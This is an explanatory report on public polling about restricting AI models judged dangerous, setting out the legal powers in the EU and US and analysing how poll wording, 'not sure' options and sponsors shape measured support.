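# Public support for restricting AI models judged dangerous

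## What can be restricted, and how opinion about it is measured

An AI model is a program that a company has trained on large amounts of data and that people use to write, code, search or carry out other tasks. The company usually runs the model on computers it controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. In 2026 some of these became so good at finding weaknesses in software that the United States government helped decide who could use them. That year the European Union also began to enforce a law that lets it ask a company to take a model off the market.

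Pollsters have asked the public about restricting AI many times, mainly in the United States, and people disagree about what the answers mean. Some think a firm majority would back stopping a model that somebody has judged dangerous. Others think this support is soft and would shrink once respondents heard the downsides of a restriction. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Two polls can both be described as measuring support for "restricting AI" when one is about a pause in research and the other is about a data center at the edge of town.

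### Five kinds of restriction

Slowing development means training new models more slowly, or not at all for a while. A company can do this by itself, and a government could impose it by law or by controlling the specialised chips that training needs. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

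A ban on models more capable than today's would leave current models unrestricted. Realistically, only governments could enforce such a ban, since a company that stops alone leaves its competitors free to continue. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, for example, would prohibit models that can design more capable successors until federal safeguards are in place.

Blocking release keeps a finished model from reaching the public. The developer can choose to do this, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos to a vetted group of partners working on cyber defence. A government can also ask for it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reported that OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request.

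Restricting serving means withdrawing, blocking or limiting a model that people already use, as when Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. Unlike blocking a model's release, this takes away something customers had. A company that has kept the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on its own servers can end access within hours. But if it has published them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and an order to the company would not stop them.

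The only restriction a local community can impose is to refuse data centres, and American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to do so in November 2026. Refusing a data centre stops it from being built but does not take any AI model out of service. A resident may vote for such a measure because of electricity bills or water, without having any view on whether AI models are dangerous.

(There are also bans on particular uses. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such a ban turns on what a system produces, however capable the model behind it is.)

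Poll questions often don't distinguish between kinds of restriction. One item in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey report by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, asked whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The institute acknowledges that the item specified no mechanism and lists what researchers might mean by the term: control over chips, cutting customers' access to a running model, or cutting the power to a data centre. Someone who agreed could have had any of these in mind, or no particular mechanism.

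### Which powers exist

The EU has the clearest legal power to withdraw a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, as frontier models can) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission has been able to enforce this provision since 2 August 2026.

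Several steps normally come first. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model. It can then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The AI Office can also issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

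So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. The newsletter also reported an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the rules are fully enforced, up to fines and removal from the market.

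The United States has no comparable statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary pre-release review, meaning testing or approval before a model reaches the public. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

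Ten days later the administration turned to export law. The Commerce Department controls what Americans may send abroad, and it counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. Anthropic received such a letter covering access by any foreign national. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it closed the models to everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to govern access to an AI model.

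The controls face a legal difficulty because a customer who types a question never receives the model's weights. The export rules cover a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The essay considers the likely reply that a foreign laboratory can extract the technology indirectly by training its own model on millions of answers from an American one, but still finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

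Critics say the result is a licensing system in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that developers now comply with "voluntary" requests because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The government finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in August but had not published it by mid-October. The think tank wants Congress to grant such a power temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts.

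Congress is considering proposals to restrict AI models judged dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Legislators were still rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

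New York's RAISE Act originally forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed the prohibition when they amended the law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

### Who judges, and by what test

A model "judged dangerous" needs a judge and a test, and the existing and proposed powers differ on both.

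| Power | Who judges | Test | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 (EU) | European Commission | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Director of the National Security Agency | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | In force, voluntary |
| Export-control letter (US) | Commerce Department | Military-intelligence use, which Commerce did not explain | Rescinded June 2026 |
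| FRONTIER Act (US) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | Bill |

A voter might trust the National Security Agency to judge whether a model is dangerous but not trust a cabinet secretary to do so, or might trust neither and prefer independent experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving the government the power to block a model based on a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The judges also sometimes disagree. In the Fable case, the government thought the flaw in the model's safeguards was serious, while the company thought it was minor.

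"Dangerous" is just as open to interpretation. It may refer to misuse, such as using a model for cyberattacks or weapons, or to loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Many respondents may be thinking of lost jobs. Polls measure perceived danger, or how harmful people believe models are or will become, which can differ a good deal from benchmark results.

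Most poll questions don't specify who would judge whether a model is dangerous, or by what test. According to the summary of its report, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents about a ban on systems more powerful than today's "until research proves them safe". Respondents had to decide for themselves whose research would count and what would qualify as proof.

### How to read a poll

The same survey is a useful example because the institute published its methods and full question wording. It ran on 10 and 11 June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters, people the pollster expects to vote. Other polls sample all adults. Likely voters tend to be older and to follow politics more closely, so the two kinds of sample will give different results wherever older and younger people disagree about AI, even when both are accurate. A sample of likely voters is a better guide to an election, while a sample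 of all adults is a better guide to what the public as a whole wants.

The respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys. The institute then weighted the answers, counting some people's more than others' so that the sample matched the population on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less weight to anyone who failed its attention checks, since some panel members click through without reading. People who take online surveys may well use AI tools more than other people do, and the weighting would not correct for this because it adjusts only for the traits listed.

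The institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points. The usual formula for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,007, this gives ±3.1 points. The published margin is presumably larger because weighting reduces precision. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same ±4.2-point margin.

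- The lead of one option over another within a question has a margin up to twice as large as the published one.
- A change between two polls of this size has to reach about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
- A subgroup of 200 has a margin of about ±7 points before weighting and perhaps ±9 after it. This matters for crosstabs, which break a result down by party, age or another answer, far more than for toplines, the results for the whole sample.

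None of this arithmetic covers a skewed panel or a leading question. Those errors can easily be bigger, and no published margin includes them.

Polls on AI differ most in question format. An agree-or-disagree question presents one statement, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or haste or because the statement sounds reasonable. The off-switch question had this format. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two policies, which avoids this tendency to agree, but the result depends on which alternative the pollster offers. For example, a ban will look more popular when the alternative is no rules than when it is moderate rules.

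Leaving out a "not sure" option can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose that 45% favour withdrawing a model, 30% oppose it and 25% are not sure. If the poll drops the "not sure" option and the undecided split in the same proportions, measured support rises to 60%, although respondents know no more than before. On a subject that many people have barely considered, the size of the "not sure" group is a finding in itself. A poll of support can also miss salience, which is how much an issue affects how people vote, because a respondent can endorse a policy in seconds and never think of it again.

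An advocacy group or AI company that pays for a poll decides what to ask, which objections to mention and which number to feature, so it can get a helpful result without falsifying anything. When a sponsor has a stake in the result, that is a reason to read the exact wording before the headline. A poll without published wording deserves little weight.

An invented question, in two versions, shows how these choices add up. The first reads:

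> Do you agree or disagree that the government should stop companies from offering AI models that are dangerous?

The second reads:

> Government testers say a popular AI model could help criminals break into computer networks. The company that makes it says the risk is small. Should the government order the company to withdraw the model until it fixes the problem, or should the company keep it available while it works on a fix? Or are you not sure?

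The first version assumes the danger, so respondents who disagree have to defend offering dangerous products. It doesn't specify who judges the danger or mention any downside to a restriction, and "offering" covers both blocking release and restricting serving. The second version covers only restricting serving. It specifies who judges the danger, mentions a dispute, states that many customers would lose the model, and includes a "don't know" option. Someone could consistently agree with the first version and choose to keep the model available in the second.

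The second version is not neutral either, because "popular" and "while it works on a fix" make keeping the model available sound mild. A pollster who deleted the company's denial, or replaced "criminals" with "terrorists", would probably find more support for withdrawal.

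## The case that most people would back blocking a dangerous model

Pollsters have asked real questions much like the shorter of those two invented ones. In June 2026, about four in five American adults told the polling firm Verasight that the federal government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Republicans and Democrats agreed at nearly the same rate. Other firms, with different sponsors and wordings, have found majorities about as large, and people who think the support is solid rely on that repetition as much as on any single figure. In early 2025, Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, already described support for the institute's main policies as "really strong on both sides of the aisle" in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

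### Verasight's question on blocking release

Verasight asked 1,690 adults how far they supported or opposed three AI regulations (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). The survey ran on 18 and 19 June 2026, about a week after the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5. One regulation would give the federal government "the authority to block the release of an AI system" if the system "is found to pose a risk". The other two covered safety disclosure and independent review of companies' most powerful systems. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the results by party.

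| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish the results of safety tests | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent evaluators must review systems before deployment | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| The federal government may block release | 81% | 83% | 80% |

The margin of error for the whole sample is ±2.8 points. The three-point gap between the parties on blocking release is too small to mean anything: even if each party supplied 600 of the respondents, chance alone could easily produce it. (Verasight's article on the results gives the fieldwork as 18 to 29 June. That is probably a slip, since 29 June is the day the article came out.)

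The survey's wording sets a low bar because it mentions only "a risk", while the FRONTIER Act's test is an "imminent catastrophic risk". People who wanted the government to step in only in emergencies had good reason to object to such a broad power, but fewer than one in five respondents objected. Some who didn't object may have read "a risk" as "a serious risk".

The Democrats' answer is also striking because in June 2026 the power would have gone to the Trump administration, which was then in a public dispute with Anthropic. Verasight asked separately who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. If people were simply answering as partisans, Democrats should have been much warier.

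Respondents in this survey supported proposals rather easily. Verasight told half of them that an unnamed senator wanted AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% were in favour. But only 21% strongly favoured the transfer, whereas at least 40% of every age group strongly supported the power to block a model's release. A readiness to agree does not seem to fully explain that strong support for blocking.

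The 81% who would let the government block a release may well include many people who had no settled view and picked the answer that sounded sensible. Respondents could strongly support, support, oppose or strongly oppose, but they couldn't say that they weren't sure. When Verasight did offer that option, in the question about who should have the final say, 35% took it, while 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. Without the unsure, the government's share would be 77%, which is close to the 81%. Even so, among people who took a side on the final say, supporters of the government outnumbered supporters of the companies by more than three to one.

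### What other pollsters found

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

The 86% figure is weaker evidence of firm support than it looks. Mentioning a drawback usually makes a policy less popular, but most of these respondents wouldn't have considered slower development a drawback. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, 47% said they should slow down and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The clause about slowing down may have made the policy more attractive to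 these people. The question also doesn't specify what would happen to a model that failed the standards. Its wording implies that the company couldn't offer the model, but a supporter might have been thinking of a fine.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report dated 1 October, describes overwhelming support for independent "safety benchmarks". It adds that 81% of respondents put safety ahead of innovation. The report is based on Quinnipiac's poll, which is also the source of the downside it mentions, so counting it as a separate poll would count the same results twice.

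A poll of Republican voters tests the view on the group that might be expected to resist regulation most. Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them from 8 to 10 May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, with a margin of error of ±4 points. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports a choice between three approaches to oversight:

- 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems.
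- 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily.
- 12% wanted no testing standards of either kind.

Three weeks later the White House chose voluntary review, the approach closer to what the 17% wanted.

The same survey contains a question that is better designed than Verasight's in most respects. Morning Consult asked Republicans to imagine that national security experts had found "a serious cybersecurity or biological threat" in a new AI system, then asked whether Washington should be able to hold the system back "until those risks are addressed". In response, 81% said yes, 8% said no and 10% were not sure. The question specifies who judges the danger, what kind of danger it is and when the restriction would end, and it lets people say that they don't know. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about ten to one, and their share was close to the 80% that Verasight found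 among Republicans a month later with a looser question and no "not sure" option.

The sponsor had a stake in these results. In the week it published them, it also wrote to the White House recommending mandatory testing of frontier models, as Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. The order of the questions probably also raised support for delaying release, since that item came last of ten. By then respondents had considered terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and had read that President Trump favoured safeguards and was considering government testing. Another question offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, and "neither". The 91% who picked one of the first two are weak evidence of support, because anyone who wanted lighter oversight had to choose "neither".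 A neutral sponsor asking the delay question first might have found less support, though the figure would have to be far lower to threaten the majority.

Older polls and polls on broader questions point the same way:

- A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.
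- The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties favoured all five, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.
- In December 2025 Fox News reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
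- Early in 2026, 65% of Americans thought that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).

The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions have also produced majorities in both parties for government approval before release.

A single skewed panel or unlucky sample can't explain a result that this many pollsters found. The firms recruited people in different ways, and only some worked for advocacy groups. But agreement between polls doesn't rule out errors that they share. If most of them describe a sensible-sounding safeguard and ask whether people want it, each will pick up the same tendency to agree, and another poll of that kind would add very little evidence.

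Distrust of AI companies is a plausible explanation for such large majorities on a subject that many people know little about. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations that the companies themselves propose, 9% thought the main purpose was to protect the public, while 43% thought it was to benefit the companies. Among Republicans in Morning Consult's survey, 82% agreed that "Big Tech" companies developing powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves. People can want someone other than the seller to check a model without having an opinion about that particular model. If distrust explains their answers, support should be fairly stable, because people distrusted the companies before they heard of frontier models.

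### Where the parties differ

Democrats and Republicans don't agree about AI in general. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

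The overall figure is in line with the 63% that Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports for February. Pew's respondents could also say they weren't sure, and 16% did.

In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important for the government to grow the economy and compete with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to think it highly important to reduce environmental harm. Most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

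Data centres divide the parties even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed building one in their community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy told the station that voters of both parties shared the preference for guardrails, but he gave no breakdown by party.

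The gap between Democrats and Republicans gets smaller as poll questions focus on a more specific danger. It was about 25 points on pace and 30 on data centres. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about a "formal review process" for new models, and the gap was 12 points, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. It was nine points on Gallup's question about keeping safety rules and three on Verasight's question about blocking release. These polls differ in too many ways to prove a pattern, but there is a reason to expect one. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much economic growth they would give up to be safe, and respondents asked about a model already described as dangerous don't have to consider either issue.

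Many Republicans must therefore support blocking dangerous models without wanting AI to slow down. If 80% of them would let the government block a risky release and only about half think AI is moving too fast, then at least 30% hold only the first view. This assumes that both polls describe the same population and that opinion didn't shift much between June and October. A politician who opposes any slowdown could support letting the government block particular models and still agree with a large share of Republican voters.

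Attaching a politician's name to a proposal can divide the parties again. Verasight told the other half of its sample that the senator behind the stock transfer was Bernie Sanders. Republican support was 48% in that half, compared with 59% in the half that didn't see his name. The question about blocking release mentioned only "the federal government", so the two parties' near-identical answers show how people respond before a particular president or senator backs the policy.

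### Outside the United States

Few polls from other countries include comparable questions. The closest are from the United Kingdom, and in one way they are more relevant than most American polls because they concern AI that is already in use.

NatCen, a British research institute, ran a survey in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Respondents came from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random and can't volunteer (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). Of 3,513 UK residents, 88% considered it important for government or regulators to be able to halt the use of an AI product judged to carry "a risk of serious harm" (Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with* (2025)). Calling this power important is a weaker commitment than saying they would use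 it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute followed this with a representative poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 85% supported a power to remove harmful tools from public access and 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm. In the same poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Parker, an associate director of the institute, was arguing for stricter regulation. Her article summarises the questions about the two powers without giving their full wording.

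Both British surveys use the broad terms AI "products" or "tools". The 2024 survey also covered facial recognition in policing, driverless cars and software that assesses welfare claims. Only 40% of its respondents had ever used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Respondents who wanted regulators to be able to stop a harmful product may have been thinking of a faulty facial recognition system rather than a language model.

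The evidence for the European Union is older and vaguer. In January and February 2023, a survey covering nine EU countries and the United Kingdom found that 92% of respondents agreed that AI "requires careful management", compared with 91% in the United States. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues acknowledge in *Preliminary Survey Results* that such a statement invites people to agree. It is also compatible with almost any policy, so the survey does not indicate whether Europeans would want the Commission to withdraw a model.

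### A stipulated danger and an unreleased model

The questions that come nearest to the subject have similar structures, which are easier to see side by side.

| Poll | Danger | Who establishes it | Action | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US adults, June 2026 | "A risk" | Not stated | Block release | 81% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters, May 2026 | Serious cyber or biological threat | National security experts | Delay release | 81% |
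| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Not stated | Independent standards | Require companies to meet the standards | 86% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK residents, November 2024 | Risk of serious harm | Not stated | Stop use | 88% (call the power important) |
| Parker, UK adults, late 2025 | Harm | Not stated | Halt use and distribution | 89% |

In every row except Quinnipiac's, the pollster told respondents to assume the danger was real. In practice, a government announces that a model is dangerous and people decide whether to believe it. If a share *q* of the public accepts the finding, and support for a restriction is *a* among those people and *b* among everyone else, overall support is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

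Verasight's 81% is at best an estimate of support for blocking a model among people who accept the finding that it is dangerous. None of the five questions measures how many people would accept that finding, or how many of those who rejected it would still support blocking. If 30% of those who rejected it supported blocking, which is only a guess, and 60% of the public accepted the finding, overall support would be about 61%. Support would stay above half as long as roughly 40% of the public accepted the finding. A majority could therefore back blocking even if many people doubted the finding, but it would be much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

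The American questions also concern models that nobody is using yet, so supporters weren't agreeing to give anything up. About seven in ten of Verasight's respondents had used an AI tool in the previous 30 days. The firm asked whether the government should be able to stop a future model, but not whether it should be able to take away one they already used.

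## The case that this support weakens when costs and alternatives are named

People who think public support for blocking a dangerous model is weak can accept all of those figures, but they question how much respondents had to weigh up. Almost everyone approves of safety when a question offers no competing benefit. Most people know little about how companies build and test frontier models, so they answer out of general caution, and a good argument on the other side might change their minds. They also tend to choose something milder than a prohibition when a pollster offers it. If this is right, an order to withdraw a real model would meet much more resistance than the polls suggest, because the company would propose a milder remedy and customers would soon find out what they had lost.

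The clearest evidence that people prefer milder measures comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters.

### A ban that beats no rules and loses to standards

The AI Policy Institute compared three policies in pairs and reported the results in *AI Toplines* (2026). Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", which the institute also calls mandatory standards, companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Under a ban, building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe.

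| Choice offered | Stricter option | Milder option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

As a group, these voters ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. This order would be expected if most people see the policies on a scale from lax to strict and prefer something in the middle. They would support the ban if the only alternative were no regulation, but switch to standards if those were offered.

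At most 21% of voters can have had the ban as their first choice, because anyone who did would also have chosen it over standards. At least 42% (63 − 21), or two-thirds of the ban's supporters, chose it over no regulation but not over standards. At least 44% (66 + 78 − 100) put standards first. These figures assume that the same people answered all three questions and answered them consistently. The AI Policy Institute itself reads the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition.

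Support for the ban fell in both parties when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

The drop looks even steeper beside another question in the survey, where 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". That is close to what the ban would do, although "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than those currently in existence". About four in five voters endorsed waiting when they could only accept or reject it, but about one in five chose it when they could have standards instead. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the standards option was also presented as a way to keep AI under human control.

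These pairings give sceptics only indirect evidence about support for blocking a dangerous model. The ban covers every system more powerful than today's, including those in which nobody has found a fault, whereas a power to block applies to a model that somebody has judged dangerous. The standards option leaves open what happens to a model that falls short. If the company can't release it, the 66% who chose standards chose a form of blocking. A better test would ask people to choose between withdrawing a particular model and keeping it available while it is fixed, but the institute did not ask that.

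The published wording of these three questions mentions no cost for either the standards or the ban, and the standards option lists two catastrophes it would prevent. This doesn't match the institute's report, which describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The three questions also came late in the survey, after others had brought up bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control. They are good evidence that support for a strict measure depends on the alternative, but they don't test how support changes when people hear about a cost.

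### Why support for oversight ranges from 59% to 78%

Some of the survey's other questions do mention costs. The institute counts eight wordings of a question about federal oversight of advanced AI, and the share in favour varies by 19 points across them.

| Oversight option | Alternative or stated objection | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
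| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Companies test their own models; red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review process | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government national-security testing | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |

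When the question offered two policies, oversight did worse if the alternative was more reasonable. Hardly anybody wants no regulation, but nearly a quarter of voters will accept standards that companies set and check themselves.

Four of the questions include a warning about slower progress. Support in those four ranges from 59% to 71%, so the warning can't explain the difference. Who does the testing may matter more. Congress would make companies test their own systems in the 71% question, while government experts would do the testing in the 59% question, and in June 2026 those experts worked for the Trump administration. Testing by government experts had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, while the parties tied at 72% on the bill in Congress. Question order may also have contributed, since the 59% question was the survey's first about AI and the 71% question came after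 twenty others, many of them about dangers.

The 78% figure for public support for oversight comes from the question wording with the least attractive alternative. The AI Policy Institute concedes in its web summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question", but a majority supported oversight on all eight questions. Even on the question with the least support, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, and opposition never exceeded 24%.

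The survey's most fully argued objection accompanied a proposal outside the eight, to work with other countries on shared safety standards. Respondents read that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it. The majority was much smaller here, but because the proposal is different, that may reflect doubts about foreign entanglement as much as the stronger argument. This is still the closest the survey comes to weighing safety against national rivalry in concrete terms.

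### When the government and a company disagree

Two similar-sounding questions in Verasight's June survey drew very different answers. While 81% of adults supported a federal power to block a risky release, only 49% gave the government the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and another 35% were not sure. At least 32% of adults therefore supported the power to block without also giving the government the final say.

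The "not sure" option, which the blocking question lacked, seems to account for a good part of the gap. Verasight's breakdown by age supports this. Among people under 30, 22% were unsure who should have the final say, and the gap between support for blocking (80%) and the government's share (58%) was 22 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, 42% were unsure and the gap was 38 points (82% against 44%). Excluding unsure respondents, the government's share is between 73% and 81% in every age group, only a little below support for blocking.

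But the questions differ in more than that option, and the survey gives no way to separate the effects. The blocking question assumed the risk was real, whereas in the final-say question the companies and the government disagree about safety, so the risk may not exist. The final-say question also gave respondents a reason to side with the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", but none to side with the government. It also covered every kind of dispute, and a person might want the government to be able to stop a release but not to overrule a company that was more cautious than the government.

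Just before the final-say question, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Giving that answer probably made them more willing to say they were unsure on the next question.

Some of the hesitation may be about the government itself. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*,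 2025).

Distrust of the official giving the order is a stronger point for the sceptics than the 35% who were unsure. A poll can ask about "the federal government" or leave out who judges the model dangerous, but a real order comes from a particular official whom many people distrust. Those people wouldn't necessarily side with the company, though. When Verasight asked people to consider a dispute, only 15% wanted the company to win.

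### Safety against speed, leadership and innovation

Several polls have asked people to choose between safety and something else of value. Safety won by a wide margin in all of them.

- Gallup's survey, in which 80% of adults would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, attached a cost to the other answer too. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that only 9% would develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.
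- A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, used global leadership as the alternative. Ensuring that AI is developed "safely and responsibly" was more important to 73%, and staying ahead of the rest of the world to 23%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- The Fox News question of December 2025, on which eight in ten preferred a careful approach, used staying ahead of countries like China. The sample was 1,001 registered voters, interviewed from 12 to 15 December.
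- Fox News surveyed another 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026 and asked which should come first in regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, gives 80% for protecting the public interest and 19% for promoting innovation.

The Fox samples are better than most in this field because the pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file. The wording is weaker, since "careful", "safely and responsibly" and "protecting the public interest" are hard to oppose. A tougher question would state a consequence of the safe option, for example that a new model would reach American hospitals a year late.

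In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 55% of respondents said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, 18 points fewer than had put safety ahead of global leadership. Another 13% said it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third were not sure or did not answer. The majority shrank when the question moved from a value to an action, mainly because people became uncertain.

Young people's answers also shifted between the two Fox questions. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer the careful approach. In May, they were much less likely to put the public interest ahead of innovation (66%, compared with 88% of the older group). Opinion may have changed in five months, and results from subgroups this small are unreliable. But "stay ahead of countries like China" may also appeal more to older voters and "innovation" to younger ones. If so, the results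 depended partly on which competing goal the pollster named.

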